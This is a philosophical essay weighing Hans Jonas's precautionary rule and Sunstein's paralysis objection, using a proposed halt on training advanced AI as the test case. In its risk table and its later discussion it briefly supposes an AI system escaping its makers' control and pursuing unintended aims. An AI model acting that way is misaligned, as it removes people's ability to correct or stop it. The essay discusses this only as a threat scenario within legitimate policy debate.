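# Does putting fear first freeze progress? Objections to Hans Jonas's ethics applied to AI, and the replies

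## Jonas's rule and three objections to it

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher who taught in New York from the 1950s. He is best known for arguing that when an invention could end or ruin human life, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. He made this argument in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), translated into English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, with nuclear war, ecological damage and genetic engineering in mind. His rule now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. In 2023, leaders of the AI industry ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics have revived the old objections that such a rule forbids every course of action, stops innovation, or causes deaths by delaying new medicines.

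Jonas came to ethics late. He studied under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger in the 1920s, left Germany in 1933, fought in the British army, and wrote about ancient Gnosticism and then the philosophy of biology before he turned to technology. The 1979 book was the first he had written in German since emigrating (Franzini Tibaldeo 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). According to Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, the German public was just becoming aware of ecological and nuclear dangers, and the environmental movement adopted the book but read it selectively. *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age* reports that it sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany alone, even though much of it is about metaphysics.

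In his lecture *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that all earlier ethics dealt with actions whose effects were close at hand. "Love thy neighbour", for example, concerns a neighbour who is alive now. Acting well didn't require science either, and Kant thought that an ordinary mind could tell what honesty demanded without foreseeing what would happen in the world. Jonas thought modern technology had changed this, because its effects spread across the planet and down the generations, accumulate, and often can't be undone. People now need to know those effects in order to act well, but nobody can predict them well enough. Jonas calls this "the excess of our power to act over our power to foresee", and he concludes that ignorance of the final consequences is itself a reason for restraint.

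A critic could object that if nobody can foresee the harms, presumably nobody can foresee the benefits either, and it isn't obvious why ignorance should favour restraint over experiment. Jonas's answer comes later, with his reasons for preferring the bad forecast.

Jonas's imperative is that people should act so that the effects of what they do are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He offers four wordings, the plainest being "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He borrowed the form from Kant, who had asked whether a person could will the principle behind an action as a law for everyone, but he acknowledged a difference. Kant's test looks for a contradiction, and there is none in wanting a good life now even if it means no humanity later. Jonas thinks this is wrong all the same. He addressed the imperative to public policy,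 since private conduct rarely has effects on that scale.

The word "genuine" means that survival alone would not satisfy the duty. Jonas cared less about whether future people will be happy than about whether they will still be capable of responsibility, so a comfortable species that had lost that capacity would also count as a failure.

Because logic alone can't establish the duty, Jonas based it on a metaphysical argument that being is better than non-being. Theis considers this the most problematic side of his ethics, but the decision rule can be defended without it. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, defends the rule as a consequentialist, someone who judges choices by their results. He argues that the loss from human extinction would be so vast that ruling out gambles that risk it will do better than weighing each one as it arises. So a critic who refutes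 Jonas's metaphysics hasn't yet refuted the rule, which is what the three objections are about.

### What the fear is for

Jonas calls his method the heuristics of fear. A heuristic is an aid to discovery, and Jonas thinks people discover what they value by imagining its loss. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he writes, so moral philosophy should consult fears before wishes.

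Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, brings together the passages that explain how fear is supposed to work in Jonas's ethics. Jonas sets out two duties. The first is to work out, with whatever help science can give, what a technology might do to people who don't exist yet. This thought leaves most people unmoved, since they have no attachment to those descendants and won't share their fate, so the second duty is to let it sink in. Jonas describes this as an education of feeling and contrasts it with the fear in Thomas Hobbes, the dread of violent death, which overcomes a person unbidden. Once people feel the fear Jonas has in mind, what they recoil from shows them what they were attached to.

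The 1972 lecture contains a good example, though it doesn't use the term. Jonas considers the prospect that biology might slow ageing or even halt it. If people stopped dying altogether, births would have to end too, leaving a world of old acquaintances in which nobody sees anything for the first time. Hardly anyone would list a steady supply of newcomers among the things they value, but they might after picturing a world without them. Jonas did not demand an end to research on ageing, and he denied that he was predicting anything. His point was that the prospect raised a question no earlier ethical thinker had needed to ask.

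This exercise takes very little forecasting skill. For discovering a principle a bare possibility will do, and Jonas held that the principle, once found, is no shakier because the scenario was speculative. He also kept the claims for fear modest, calling it "an extremely useful first word" in the search for the good and explicitly not the last. Franzini Tibaldeo adds that the imperative doesn't rest on fear at all, contrary to what some critics have supposed. (Whether fear can do even this job without tipping into technophobia is a separate dispute.)

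### The bad forecast first

Jonas's rule for deciding what to do, the priority of the bad prognosis, is to act on the worse forecast when the stakes are catastrophic and the forecasts are in doubt. In the preface to the English edition, he calls it a pragmatic rule, "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", and derives it from the size of the stakes and how poorly we can predict. A person could accept the heuristics of fear but reject this rule, using dark scenarios to find out what they care about and then deciding by ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

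The rule governs action and leaves belief alone. Rendall explains the difference with fire insurance, in an example that goes back to the economist Martin Weitzman. One adviser puts the chance of your house burning down this year at 1 in 10,000, another at 1 in 1,000. You trust the optimist more, 60 to 40. A policy costs $200 and would pay out $500,000. The expected payout is

0.6 × (1/10,000) × $500,000 + 0.4 × (1/1,000) × $500,000 = $30 + $200 = $230,

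which exceeds the premium. You should buy the policy, and in that sense act on the forecast you find less believable. There is a limit, though. With these numbers, insurance stops being worth it once your trust in the pessimist drops below one third. Bad forecasts get extra pull here because more hangs on them, and they can still lose.

Jonas's wording of his rule is not entirely consistent. In the German text, which the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)* excerpts, the prophecy of doom should get *mehr Gehör*, more of a hearing, than the prophecy of salvation. This seems to give predictions of harm extra weight, which large enough benefits could still outweigh. But he bases it on the axiom that nobody may ever make "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" a stake in a gamble, which is a veto that no amount of benefit can override. A critic may therefore refute the veto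 without refuting the case for giving predictions of harm extra weight.

Jonas recognizes that a rule like this will often look foolish afterwards. A prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", he writes in a passage highlighted in a Claremont Review of Books review, so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists later because things turned out fine. That is fair, but a warning that worked and a warning that was always false can look exactly alike in hindsight, which makes it hard to judge from the record how good the prophets are.

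In his second chapter, Jonas gives three reasons for giving a forecast of doom more weight than an equally well-founded hopeful one. Some of these reasons support his rule more than others.

Jonas argues that there are far more ways to miss a target than to hit it. This hardly matters when each miss does little harm, as in biological evolution, which moves in small steps, discards most of them, and keeps the rare success. Large-scale technology moves in big, fast steps, and some of its misses would be final. No number of successes makes up for a final miss, and people have to keep avoiding one for as long as they keep taking the gamble. Rendall mentions that the Stern Review, the British government's report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of human extinction at about 10 percent per century. At that rate, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving any one century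 but only about a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of surviving ten.

Jonas's next reason is that technology gains momentum, which may make mistakes too hard to fix as they appear. He is answering the natural reply to any call for caution, that we can go ahead and correct errors along the way. In the 1972 lecture he argued that each technical change alters the situation in which people make the next one, so earlier lessons stop applying. Success also brings money and prestige to the pursuit that produced it, which then grows at the expense of everything else. In his words, "nothing also entraps like success". By the time an error shows, too much may depend on the technology that caused it. This empirical claim is surely truer of some technologies than of others, since societies have withdrawn plenty of products once the damage became plain.

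Finally there is the inheritance. Human beings as they now are, with their capacity for responsibility, came out of a long evolution that nobody alive had any part in making. Franzini Tibaldeo quotes Jonas on "the heritage of a past evolution" and the "supreme duty to preserve it intact". Trustees don't gamble with the trust. Of the three reasons this one leans hardest on his metaphysics and is the easiest for a critic to refuse. It also seems to be the only one that yields a veto. Bad odds and lost chances of correction are grounds for giving the bad forecast a lot of weight, perhaps an enormous amount, but a big enough prize could in principle still outweigh them. (Jonas follows up with an argument about wagers, on what people may stake when the stake belongs to others.)

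As written, the rule applies only when humanity's existence or essence is at stake. It doesn't cover a drug with side effects, a bridge that might fail, or a hiring program that treats applicants unfairly. Those problems can be serious, but people can handle them with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Jonas also asks for "well-grounded possibilities of disaster" rather than "mere fearful fantasies".

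How narrow the scope is in practice depends on the word "essence". Rendall thinks the rule escapes paralysis only if its users confine it to a handful of truly apocalyptic risks, such as thermonuclear war and runaway climate change, where there is a worked-out account of how the disaster would happen. Jonas himself wasn't so sparing. He counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats, and the 1972 lecture worries about drugs that make schoolchildren more willing to learn, on the ground that each such shortcut takes something away from personal selfhood. Applied to AI, a narrow reading would catch a system that escapes human control and kills everyone. A wide one might catch a chatbot that does teenagers' thinking for them. Rendall's restriction looks right to me if the rule is to be of any use,

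 though it gives up part of what Jonas wanted to protect.

### Precaution, weak and strong

Many readers know Jonas as the founder of the precautionary principle, a family of rules in law and policy for acting against serious harm before anyone has proved it. Under the weak versions, doubt is no excuse for inaction, but how much to do is left open. The best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. Strong versions make the innovator prove safety before going ahead, so an activity doesn't happen if nobody can prove it either safe or harmful. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, leans this way by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

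Jonas's rule demands more than the weak versions, because it specifies which forecast people should act on, but it applies to far fewer cases than the strong ones.

Jonas's connection to the precautionary principle is also looser than is often assumed. Dinneen reports the general view that Jonas laid the principle's theoretical foundation, but notes that he never mentions it by name. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, is more sceptical of the connection. German lawyers speak of the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly a principle of care beforehand, while Jonas writes *Vorsicht*, ordinary caution. (West German clean-air law already required *Vorsorge* in 1974, five years before Jonas's book.) The two differ more in how they treat uncertainty. Under the legal principle, officials manage risk by taking provisional measures, balancing them against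 other interests, and adjusting them as the science improves. Jonas didn't expect the uncertainty to clear up, and his duty to the future is absolute. Guillaume finds the legal principle too weak for the dangers it addresses.

An argument against strong precaution therefore doesn't necessarily count against Jonas's rule, or vice versa. Complaining that regulators delay a harmless food additive may be a fair criticism of strong precaution but not apply to Jonas at all. However, officials can relax a provisional measure when its drawbacks grow, while a veto can't be relaxed in this way.

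### Forbidding everything, stopping progress, costing lives

The three objections to Jonas's rule are different claims, and different evidence bears on each, though critics often treat them as one.

The charge of incoherence is that if every option, including doing nothing, could lead to disaster, then a rule against risking disaster forbids every option and guides nobody. This is a logical argument, so it doesn't depend on statistics about innovation or medicine, and they can't refute it. It is also hard to reconcile with the other two objections. A rule that forbids waiting as firmly as it forbids acting can't be what makes people wait, so a critic who raises all three objections needs to explain how they fit together.

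Critics who call Jonas hostile to progress argue that if a society followed his rule, people would stop trying things and making discoveries. Some of Jonas's own statements support this charge. He wrote in the German edition that the danger calls for an ethics of preservation and prevention rather than one of progress and perfection. He accepted that hope and daring should lead at some times, but not in ours. Franzini Tibaldeo nevertheless denies that Jonas opposed progress, citing his remark that the "headlong race" is over but "guarded progress" is not. That remark shows that Jonas didn't want stagnation, but his rule could still cause it if the safeguards were strict enough to block all progress.

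Someone who objects to the harm caused by delay can accept both of the defender's points, that the rule is coherent and that science would continue, only later. If a treatment would save *L* lives a year and arrives *d* years late, about *L* × *d* people die who would otherwise have lived. Jonas knew that his ethics would require sacrifices, perhaps greater than any people had made for the sake of improvement, but he did not quantify them.

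Suppose a government bars companies from training any more capable general-purpose AI model for two years, but leaves existing models alone. A defender can answer the charge of incoherence by saying that the order forbids only one activity, and that disaster from an uncontrollable system is a better-grounded scenario than disaster from a two-year wait. That reply doesn't show that research would continue, so the defender may add that laboratories and hospitals would keep making discoveries with the models they have. This is a decent answer to the worry about progress. But if the barred model would have led to a treatment saving, say, 50,000 people a year, 100,000 people would die because of the delay, even if other research continued.

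Perhaps the defender can answer that too, by showing that the pause reduces the risk of extinction enough to justify the deaths. But the charge of incoherence may return in a new form. If a rival state ignores the order and builds the system first, with fewer safeguards, there is also a well-grounded path from the pause to catastrophe, and the rule seems both to recommend the pause and to forbid it.

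## Sunstein's argument that precaution forbids every option

The charge that precaution forbids everything owes its standard form to Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who taught at the University of Chicago when he first made it. He published it as a magazine article, *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), then at length in a law review as *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), and came back to it in a book, *Laws of Fear* (2005). The argument is short:

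1. Strong precaution forbids any step that may cause serious harm.
2. Every available step may cause serious harm, and that includes regulating and doing nothing.
3. Therefore strong precaution forbids every available step.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of precaution has to reject one of them. Anyone facing a decision will do something, even if it is only waiting, and a rule that condemns every option doesn't help them choose. Sunstein's complaint is that precaution "leads in no direction at all", not that it steers society the wrong way.

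Sunstein's argument differs from the more familiar complaint that precaution costs too much. He sees some merit in that complaint, since a government that spent heavily against every improbable danger would make its country poor. But he points out that an impoverished future is itself a serious harm, so the principle should require precautions against it too. The complaint assumes that the principle recommends some course of action, while Sunstein argues that it rules out all of them.

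Sunstein uses "strong precaution" to mean a rule that calls for regulation as soon as a danger to people or nature looks possible, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the controls. The risk has to be scientifically plausible, but the threshold is very low, and any risk that meets it creates a presumption in favour of strict controls. Some people do hold this view. Sunstein quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that governments should prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". But his argument doesn't apply to much of what is called precaution. He doesn't object to the weak versions, which he considers truisms, though useful ones against people who demand certainty before they will act. He also approves of most of the European Commission's guidelines from 2000, which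 call for proportionate measures and for weighing the costs and benefits of both action and inaction.

### Arsenic, reactors and the people moved from Chernobyl

Sunstein's most detailed case is arsenic in American drinking water. The legal limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration wanted to cut it to 10. On the worst estimate, keeping the old limit would lead to more than 100 deaths a year. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five people (six, in the magazine article). Even the new limit, which looks like the precautionary choice, might have exposed some people to more arsenic. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would force small water companies to close and their customers would dig private wells. In parts of the West and Midwest, she said, arsenic occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion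 or more, at least fourteen times the old limit.

The expense may also kill people, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Several researchers have tried to estimate how much regulatory spending it takes to cause one extra death by making households poorer. Sunstein reports figures from about $7 million to $50 million, with one of the more careful studies at $15 million. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause between about 4 and 29 deaths a year, or about 13 using the $15 million figure. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these numbers, and he grants that the whole effect is disputed. His argument only requires that reasonable people believe in it, because strong precaution requires action whenever a harm is plausible.

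An official could still reach a sensible decision on arsenic by comparing the 5 to 112 lives that the new limit might save with the 4 to 29 that might be lost because of its cost, and making some allowance for the wells. But the strong principle does not allow weighing one risk against another, so it rules out both limits.

In other cases the danger comes from whatever people use instead. A country that bans nuclear power because of the risk of an accident will probably burn more coal, which contributes to global warming. And sometimes the precaution does harm all by itself. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet authorities evacuated and relocated 400,000 people. Sunstein doubts that this was clearly justified on health grounds, and cites the radiation specialist Maurice Tubiana, who thought that somebody ought to have compared the illness it prevented with the anxiety, depression and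 suicides it may have brought. (Slow approval of new medicines, which withholds cures along with poisons, is another of his examples.)

Sunstein argues that the principle gives no guidance, and that many people think they are following it because they look at only some of the risks. He blames this on well-known biases in what people fear. Europe, for instance, has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease. He thinks this selectiveness is unavoidable, since no society could be highly precautionary about everything.

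### Running the argument on a halt to AI

An indefinite version of the ban on training more capable AI models could do serious harm, and so could having no ban.

| Possible serious harm | How it could come about | What strong precaution forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | A system more capable than its makers pursues aims they never intended, and they can't stop it | Carrying on |
| Mass death through misuse | Someone uses a model to design a pathogen or to bring down a power grid | Carrying on |
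| War over AI | One state attacks another to stop it from pulling ahead | Carrying on |
| Deaths from disease | Treatments that a better model would have found come years later | Halting |
| A worse pandemic | Scientists are slower to detect a new virus and design a vaccine | Halting |
| A dangerous system built elsewhere | A state that ignores the halt gets there first, with fewer safeguards | Halting |
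| Deaths from poverty | Lost growth leaves households poorer and less healthy | Halting |

For the last row, if the halt costs $100 billion a year in lost income, then at $15 million per life it would lead to roughly 6,700 deaths a year. This is nearly useless as a forecast, because the rate is more than twenty years old, disputed, and based on the cost of regulations rather than on lost growth. But strong precaution requires little evidence, so it admits bad forecasts both for and against a halt.

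Strong precaution also forbids compromises such as a licensing scheme or a slower pace, because they would carry some of the dangers from each half of the table.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science who defends the principle, rejects the reply that it applies only to activities and that a halt is the absence of one. The reply relies on a distinction most people accept, that killing someone is worse than failing to rescue them. Releasing a dangerous system would then count as doing harm, while forgoing a cure would only be a failure to help, so the two halves of the table wouldn't be on a par. But a regulation is something a government does. If people die because of it, the government has harmed them, whereas the case for regulating rests on a duty to help. A laboratory that decides on its own not to train a model might still be able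 to use the distinction, but a government that sends inspectors into data centres can't.

Steel also rejects the philosopher Per Sandin's reply that precaution is always relative to a particular danger. On Sandin's view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the risk of breeding resistant bacteria is a separate question. Steel sees no justification for making a decision while ignoring its plausible and serious effects. With AI, Sandin's approach would allow a safety agency to consider only extinction and a health ministry to consider only patients, and each could call its answer the precautionary one.

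So Sunstein's argument works against the principle he describes.

### What Jonas's rule forbids

Jonas's rule is much narrower than the first premise, since it forbids only gambles with the existence or essence of humanity. It doesn't cover arsenic or the relocation of 400,000 people, however terrible the move may have been for them.

This removes several rows from the table. Delayed treatments and lost income could lead to a great many deaths, but neither threatens humanity's existence, so the rule doesn't forbid a halt because of them. An attack on a power grid is removed too. If the only remaining threats came from carrying on, the rule would forbid that and permit a halt, so it wouldn't be paralysing.

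Sunstein expects a reply like this. He says that defenders can amend the principle so that it no longer forbids everything, but that it then becomes less distinctive and starts to look like an ordinary comparison of a regulation's benefits to health with its harms to health. That seems true of many amendments, but not of this one. A rule that forbids gambling with the species, however many cures the gamble might bring, is very different from a cost-benefit analysis.

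Ranking harms in this way may create a different kind of contradiction. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson proved that a fairly modest precautionary rule conflicts with three other requirements on rational choice. The rule says that when two acts could each lead to equally bad catastrophes, and the chance isn't negligible, we should prefer the act that is sufficiently less likely to end in one. Two of the requirements are standard in decision theory. The first is that a person's preferences form a complete and consistent order, and the second is that nobody prefers an act when the alternative would turn out at least as well whatever happens. The third, which Peterson calls Archimedes, is that any worsening in the odds of ordinary outcomes can be exactly offset by some reduction in the odds of a catastrophe.

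Thomas Boyer-Kassem gives a numerical example in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). Four outcomes are worth +10, +5, −5 and −10, each with a probability of 0.25. Shifting 0.10 of the probability from +10 to +5 makes the prospect worse by half a point, and shifting 0.10 from −10 to −5 makes it better by half a point, so the two changes cancel out. This is unobjectionable when the outcomes are sums of money. But the thought behind precaution is that some losses are so bad that people shouldn't trade them against ordinary gains at any rate, and somebody who thinks that has no reason to accept the Archimedes condition.

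Two of Boyer-Kassem's other objections to the theorem matter for AI. One is that it assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas many writers think precaution is most useful when there isn't one. (Nobody had thought of ozone depletion when manufacturers started using chlorofluorocarbons.) Probably nobody has a complete list of what a system more capable than people might do. The other objection is that Peterson's rule compares acts only by the single likeliest catastrophe each could cause. Suppose that building advanced AI opened up three separate routes to extinction, each with a chance of 1 in 100, while halting left open one route with a chance of 2 in 100. Peterson's rule would favour building, even though its total risk is higher, at about 3 in 100.

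Rejecting Archimedes has an implication that some people will find harder to believe than anything in Sunstein. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves impossibility results which suggest that it's hard to combine precaution, as a rule for making decisions, with a willingness to accept any trade-off between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods. Jonas's veto can stay consistent because it rules out such trade-offs. But anyone who adopts it has to accept that even a tiny increase in the risk of extinction, if it is well grounded, outweighs every treatment that medicine could ever discover.

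### How little evidence is enough

The second premise must also change. Sunstein's argument applies to Jonas only if every available step is a gamble with humanity's existence, and whether that is true depends on how much evidence it takes for a step to count as a gamble.

If a bare possibility is enough, the premise is true. Rendall borrows an example from the philosopher Neil Manson about cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The cuts could conceivably set off a worldwide depression, which could bring militarist governments to power, which could end in thermonuclear war. One can tell a similar story about almost anything, including a halt to AI. There is some support for thinking that Jonas requires only a possibility. According to Bertrand Guillaume, Jonas's focus on the worst case means that its probability isn't decisive and its possibility is sufficient. On that reading Sunstein's objection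 succeeds, because Jonas's rule forbids both cutting emissions and not cutting them.

Jonas's own demand that possibilities of disaster be "well-grounded" gives precaution a way to choose between options, and Rendall explains why a defender should keep it. If extinction counted as infinitely bad, every policy with any chance of leading to it would be infinitely bad in expectation, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. There would then be no basis for choosing between those policies. If the loss is enormous but finite, probabilities matter again. Burning more coal and burning less could both conceivably wreck the planet, but we understand well how burning more would do it, and any story about burning less is far-fetched.

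A broad reading of what Jonas calls humanity's "essence" can bring the paralysis back. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might require governments to monitor every large collection of computer chips, and perhaps everyone who knows how to use them. Jonas wanted future people to be capable of responsibility, and a critic could argue that people under that kind of supervision wouldn't be. The rule would then forbid the ban for much the same reason that it forbids the technology. A narrow reading, on which only extinction or something close to it counts as destroying that essence, avoids this problem.

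### Steel's consistency test

However, raising the standard of evidence won't always be enough. Steel points out that a precaution's harmful effects may meet the higher standard too, and then the principle still recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it. He would rather build the solution into the principle.

Steel holds that every application of the precautionary principle has three adjustable parts: how strong the evidence must be, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution follows. Filling in all three gives what he calls a version of the principle. One version is "If an activity might possibly lead to irreversible harm, ban it." Another is "If there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to irreversible harm, replace it with an alternative where feasible." The version chosen has to respect proportionality, which means that how aggressive a precaution is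 should match how plausible and severe the threat is.

Many writers on precaution appeal to proportionality, but Steel finds the idea too vague as it stands to answer Sunstein, so he defines it by two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

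A supporter of the AI halt might start with the principle "if a step could kill many people, ban it". This would ban training more capable systems, but it would also ban the halt, which could kill many people by delaying medicine. The halt therefore fails the consistency test, and the supporter needs a different version of the principle. A better one is "if there is a detailed account, backed by some evidence, of how an activity could end humanity, suspend the activity until the people doing it can show that they can control it". This still supports the halt. To use it against the halt, a critic would need an equally good account of how halting could end humanity, and deaths from cancers that AI might have cured are not enough to make that case, however many there are.

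Whether a halt passes the precautionary test depends a good deal on what kind of halt it is. If one country stops alone and a less careful rival carries on, the halt may fail the test, because it leads fairly directly to an uncontrolled system. An agreement between all the countries able to build such systems, with some way of checking compliance, removes that path. A halt that one nuclear power tried to impose on another by bombing its data centres would almost certainly fail, because it could start a nuclear war, which is among the best-grounded accounts of how humanity could come to ruin. Steel makes a similar point about preventive war, using the 2003 invasion of Iraq as his example. He argues that if no version of the precautionary principle can consistently recommend an attack, the principle can't justify it.

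The efficiency requirement then applies to the halts that remain. If suspending only the largest training runs would deal with the danger as well as a ban on all AI research would, the government should choose the suspension. The two must be equally effective, since otherwise the requirement would always favor the cheapest measure, even an empty gesture. Steel adds that these comparisons should not make scientific uncertainty a reason for endless delay. A company couldn't keep training while insisting on five more years of study to find out which restriction would be cheapest.

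This seems a good answer to most of Sunstein's cases, though it wouldn't satisfy him entirely. Steel reports a related complaint in *Laws of Fear* that people should of course take precautions that are sure to prevent a catastrophe with almost no downside, but that real environmental policy is mostly hard trade-offs. Sunstein later defended worst-case reasoning in a limited range of catastrophic cases. The hard trade-off for AI is that each option might end humanity. In that situation, the consistency test rules out the halt, and it also rules out building AI if someone proposes that as a precaution against other dangers.

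### When either choice could end humanity

Advanced AI might help people survive other threats. It could design a vaccine within days of an outbreak, or make a false alarm less likely to start a nuclear war. If a pandemic or a war could kill everyone, and AI would have prevented it, then forgoing AI is also a gamble with humanity's existence. A revised version of Sunstein's argument then works against Jonas. Jonas's rule forbids gambling with humanity's existence, and building AI and forgoing it are both such gambles, so the rule forbids both.

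In a passage that the University of Vienna excerpts, Jonas says that people may sometimes stake all that others have, for those others' own sake, but only to avert the greatest evil and never to bring about the greatest good. He concludes that this doesn't permit the great ventures of technology, because people undertake those to improve on what they already have, not to save what exists. The most ambitious goal of such ventures is an earthly paradise.

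This doesn't help a company that promises abundance, but one that builds AI to prevent extinction is claiming the one justification Jonas allows, and his reason for excluding technology wouldn't apply to it. He probably wouldn't have let anyone stake humanity itself even on these grounds, since his axiom against doing so has no exceptions, but in this case every option breaks the axiom.

The rule still excludes profit and convenience as reasons against a halt, along with a cure for a disease that kills millions but would never kill everyone. The advocate of AI has to argue from human survival alone. For pandemics, that means identifying one that would leave no survivors and giving reasons to think that more capable AI would stop it and that existing models, vaccines and quarantines would not. AI might also make the danger worse by helping someone create the pathogen. Rendall counts thermonuclear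 war among the few truly apocalyptic risks, so it clearly meets the standard of evidence. But it counts against a halt only to the extent that AI would reduce the risk, and an AI race between nuclear powers could just as well increase it.

Jonas's worry about technology's momentum also favours halting, because a government can lift a halt but can't recall a system that has escaped its control. But if a lethal virus appears in the third year of a halt, it may be too late to start building the AI that would have helped.

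Choosing between the options then requires comparing probabilities. For illustration, we can use the Stern Review's figure of a 10 percent chance of extinction per century, or about 0.1 percent a year, as the risk from all causes except AI. Suppose that advanced AI would halve this risk, but that building it now carries a one-off 5 percent chance of ending humanity. A ten-year halt would then add about 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points of risk from other causes. The halt would be worth it if researchers could use those ten years to reduce the danger from AI from 5 percent to 4 percent.

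A permanent ban does much worse on the same numbers. Humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries is about 35 percent without AI and about 57 percent with it (0.95 × 0.95¹⁰). Apart from the Stern figure, these numbers are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI would make other disasters less likely. If AI made them more likely, the ban would clearly do better. But the comparison suggests that the risk of catastrophe on both sides is a much more serious problem for people who want to give up advanced AI forever than for people who want to wait ten years.

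Rendall could accept this kind of reasoning, since he treats the loss of humanity as finite and defends Jonas's rule by its results. It's harder to see how Jonas could. He gave priority to the bad forecast because he thought people can't predict the effects of technology well enough to calculate with them, but here both forecasts are equally bad, so he could choose between them only by calculating. If the evidence for one danger is much stronger, a government can still follow his rule by avoiding that danger. If the evidence for each were about equal, the rule would forbid both building AI and not building it, as Sunstein said.

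## Whether fear guides judgement or distorts it

When both building AI and forgoing it could end in disaster, somebody has to judge which disaster is more likely. Jonas wanted people to cultivate fear before making such decisions, whereas Sunstein suspects that fear is a large part of why people make them badly. Sunstein argues that precaution forbids every option, yet people who invoke it nearly always know which option they are against. He attributes this to five habits of mind that lead them to overlook most of the risks.

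### Five ways to overlook a risk

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Examples of AI disasters come to mind easily because films and novels have featured rogue machines for decades. Bracanović (2026), in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, reports that a Google search in March 2026 gave about 595,000 results for "AI apocalypse" and 384,000 for "nuclear apocalypse". Those counts measure what people write about, not necessarily what they believe, but they suggest that the idea of an AI apocalypse is familiar. People have no equally familiar picture of someone dying of a disease that a better model would have helped to cure.

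People also give too little weight to an outcome's probability when they feel strongly about it. A 1 in 20 chance of losing control of an AI system is 500 times as great as a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a government should respond to the two very differently. But people picture the same scene in both cases. Hope can have this effect too. Someone picturing a child cured of cancer may not ask how likely the cure is.

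People also give more weight to losses than to gains. *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* (Königs, 2025) cites Sunstein's point that people fear what a new technology might do to them more than they fear missing out on its benefits. If a hospital's AI program misreads a scan, the patient has plainly suffered a loss, but if the hospital never buys the program and a tired radiologist misses the tumour, that looks like ordinary bad luck.

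Many people presume that nature is kind, so they worry more about manufactured chemicals than about natural ones. With AI, the nearest equivalent is probably a belief that the human way of doing things is safe. Critics of medical AI object that nobody can explain how some programs reach their diagnoses, but as Königs points out, human doctors often can't explain theirs either, and nobody finds this suspicious. Jonas may be open to Sunstein's criticism of the presumption that nature is kind. He wanted to keep the heritage of evolution "intact", and that heritage includes cancer as well as the human capacity for responsibility, which he valued most.

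Finally, people tend to look at the risk in front of them and miss the side effects of dealing with it. Suppose a state tries to protect patients from bad advice by banning chatbots from answering medical questions. Some patients will see a doctor instead, while others will ask strangers on the internet or do nothing. Whether the ban makes people safer depends on how many do each.

This is a plausible account of how people can think that precaution favours their side, but it doesn't show that the dangers of AI are small. The same habits can make people fear too little. Human extinction has never happened, so people who judge risks by remembered examples will underrate it. And once people are used to a technology, giving it up feels like a loss. Critics can nearly always find a bias that fits an opponent's view, so a list of biases is more useful for checking one's own.

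Jonas would have agreed that untrained feelings are a poor guide to distant dangers, which is why he wanted to educate those feelings. But he proposed to do this by making the dangers vivid, and Sunstein thinks vividness distorts people's judgement.

### A profession that has to find problems

Peter Königs, a philosopher at TU Dortmund University in Germany, thinks that academics who study the ethics of AI may judge its dangers less soberly than the public does. He argues that the way their field works leads them to present too negative a picture, even if each of them is honest.

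Philosophers in most fields try to answer open questions, such as what justice is. AI ethicists instead comment on new technologies, and by an unwritten rule their comments can't simply be favourable. Königs imagines a paper arguing that ChatGPT is good for educational justice because it makes learning materials cheap for everyone. Reviewers would find it odd, even if they agreed with it. He thinks there is a sensible reason to focus on bad news, since good news gives readers nothing to do except be pleased. But academics have to publish to keep their jobs, so AI ethicists who can't just praise AI will look for something wrong with it.

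Königs compares the result to a traveller's account of England that mentions only the weather, the hotel prices and the trains. Every complaint could be true and still give her listeners the wrong idea of the country. He suspects that ethicists also exaggerate, because their training disposes them to see moral problems, their careers give them a reason to press weak cases, and people who are hopeful about AI may choose other work. One of his examples of exaggeration is the "responsibility gap", the idea that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people there may be nobody to blame. Königs doesn't see why a commander whose drone hits civilians should escape blame because the drone acted autonomously.

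Königs acknowledges that his case is indirect, because it rests on what we would expect from the incentives. He compares the field with psychology and medicine, where journals preferred striking results and published many that other researchers couldn't reproduce. Researchers in those fields discovered this by repeating the experiments, but nobody can repeat a moral argument in that way.

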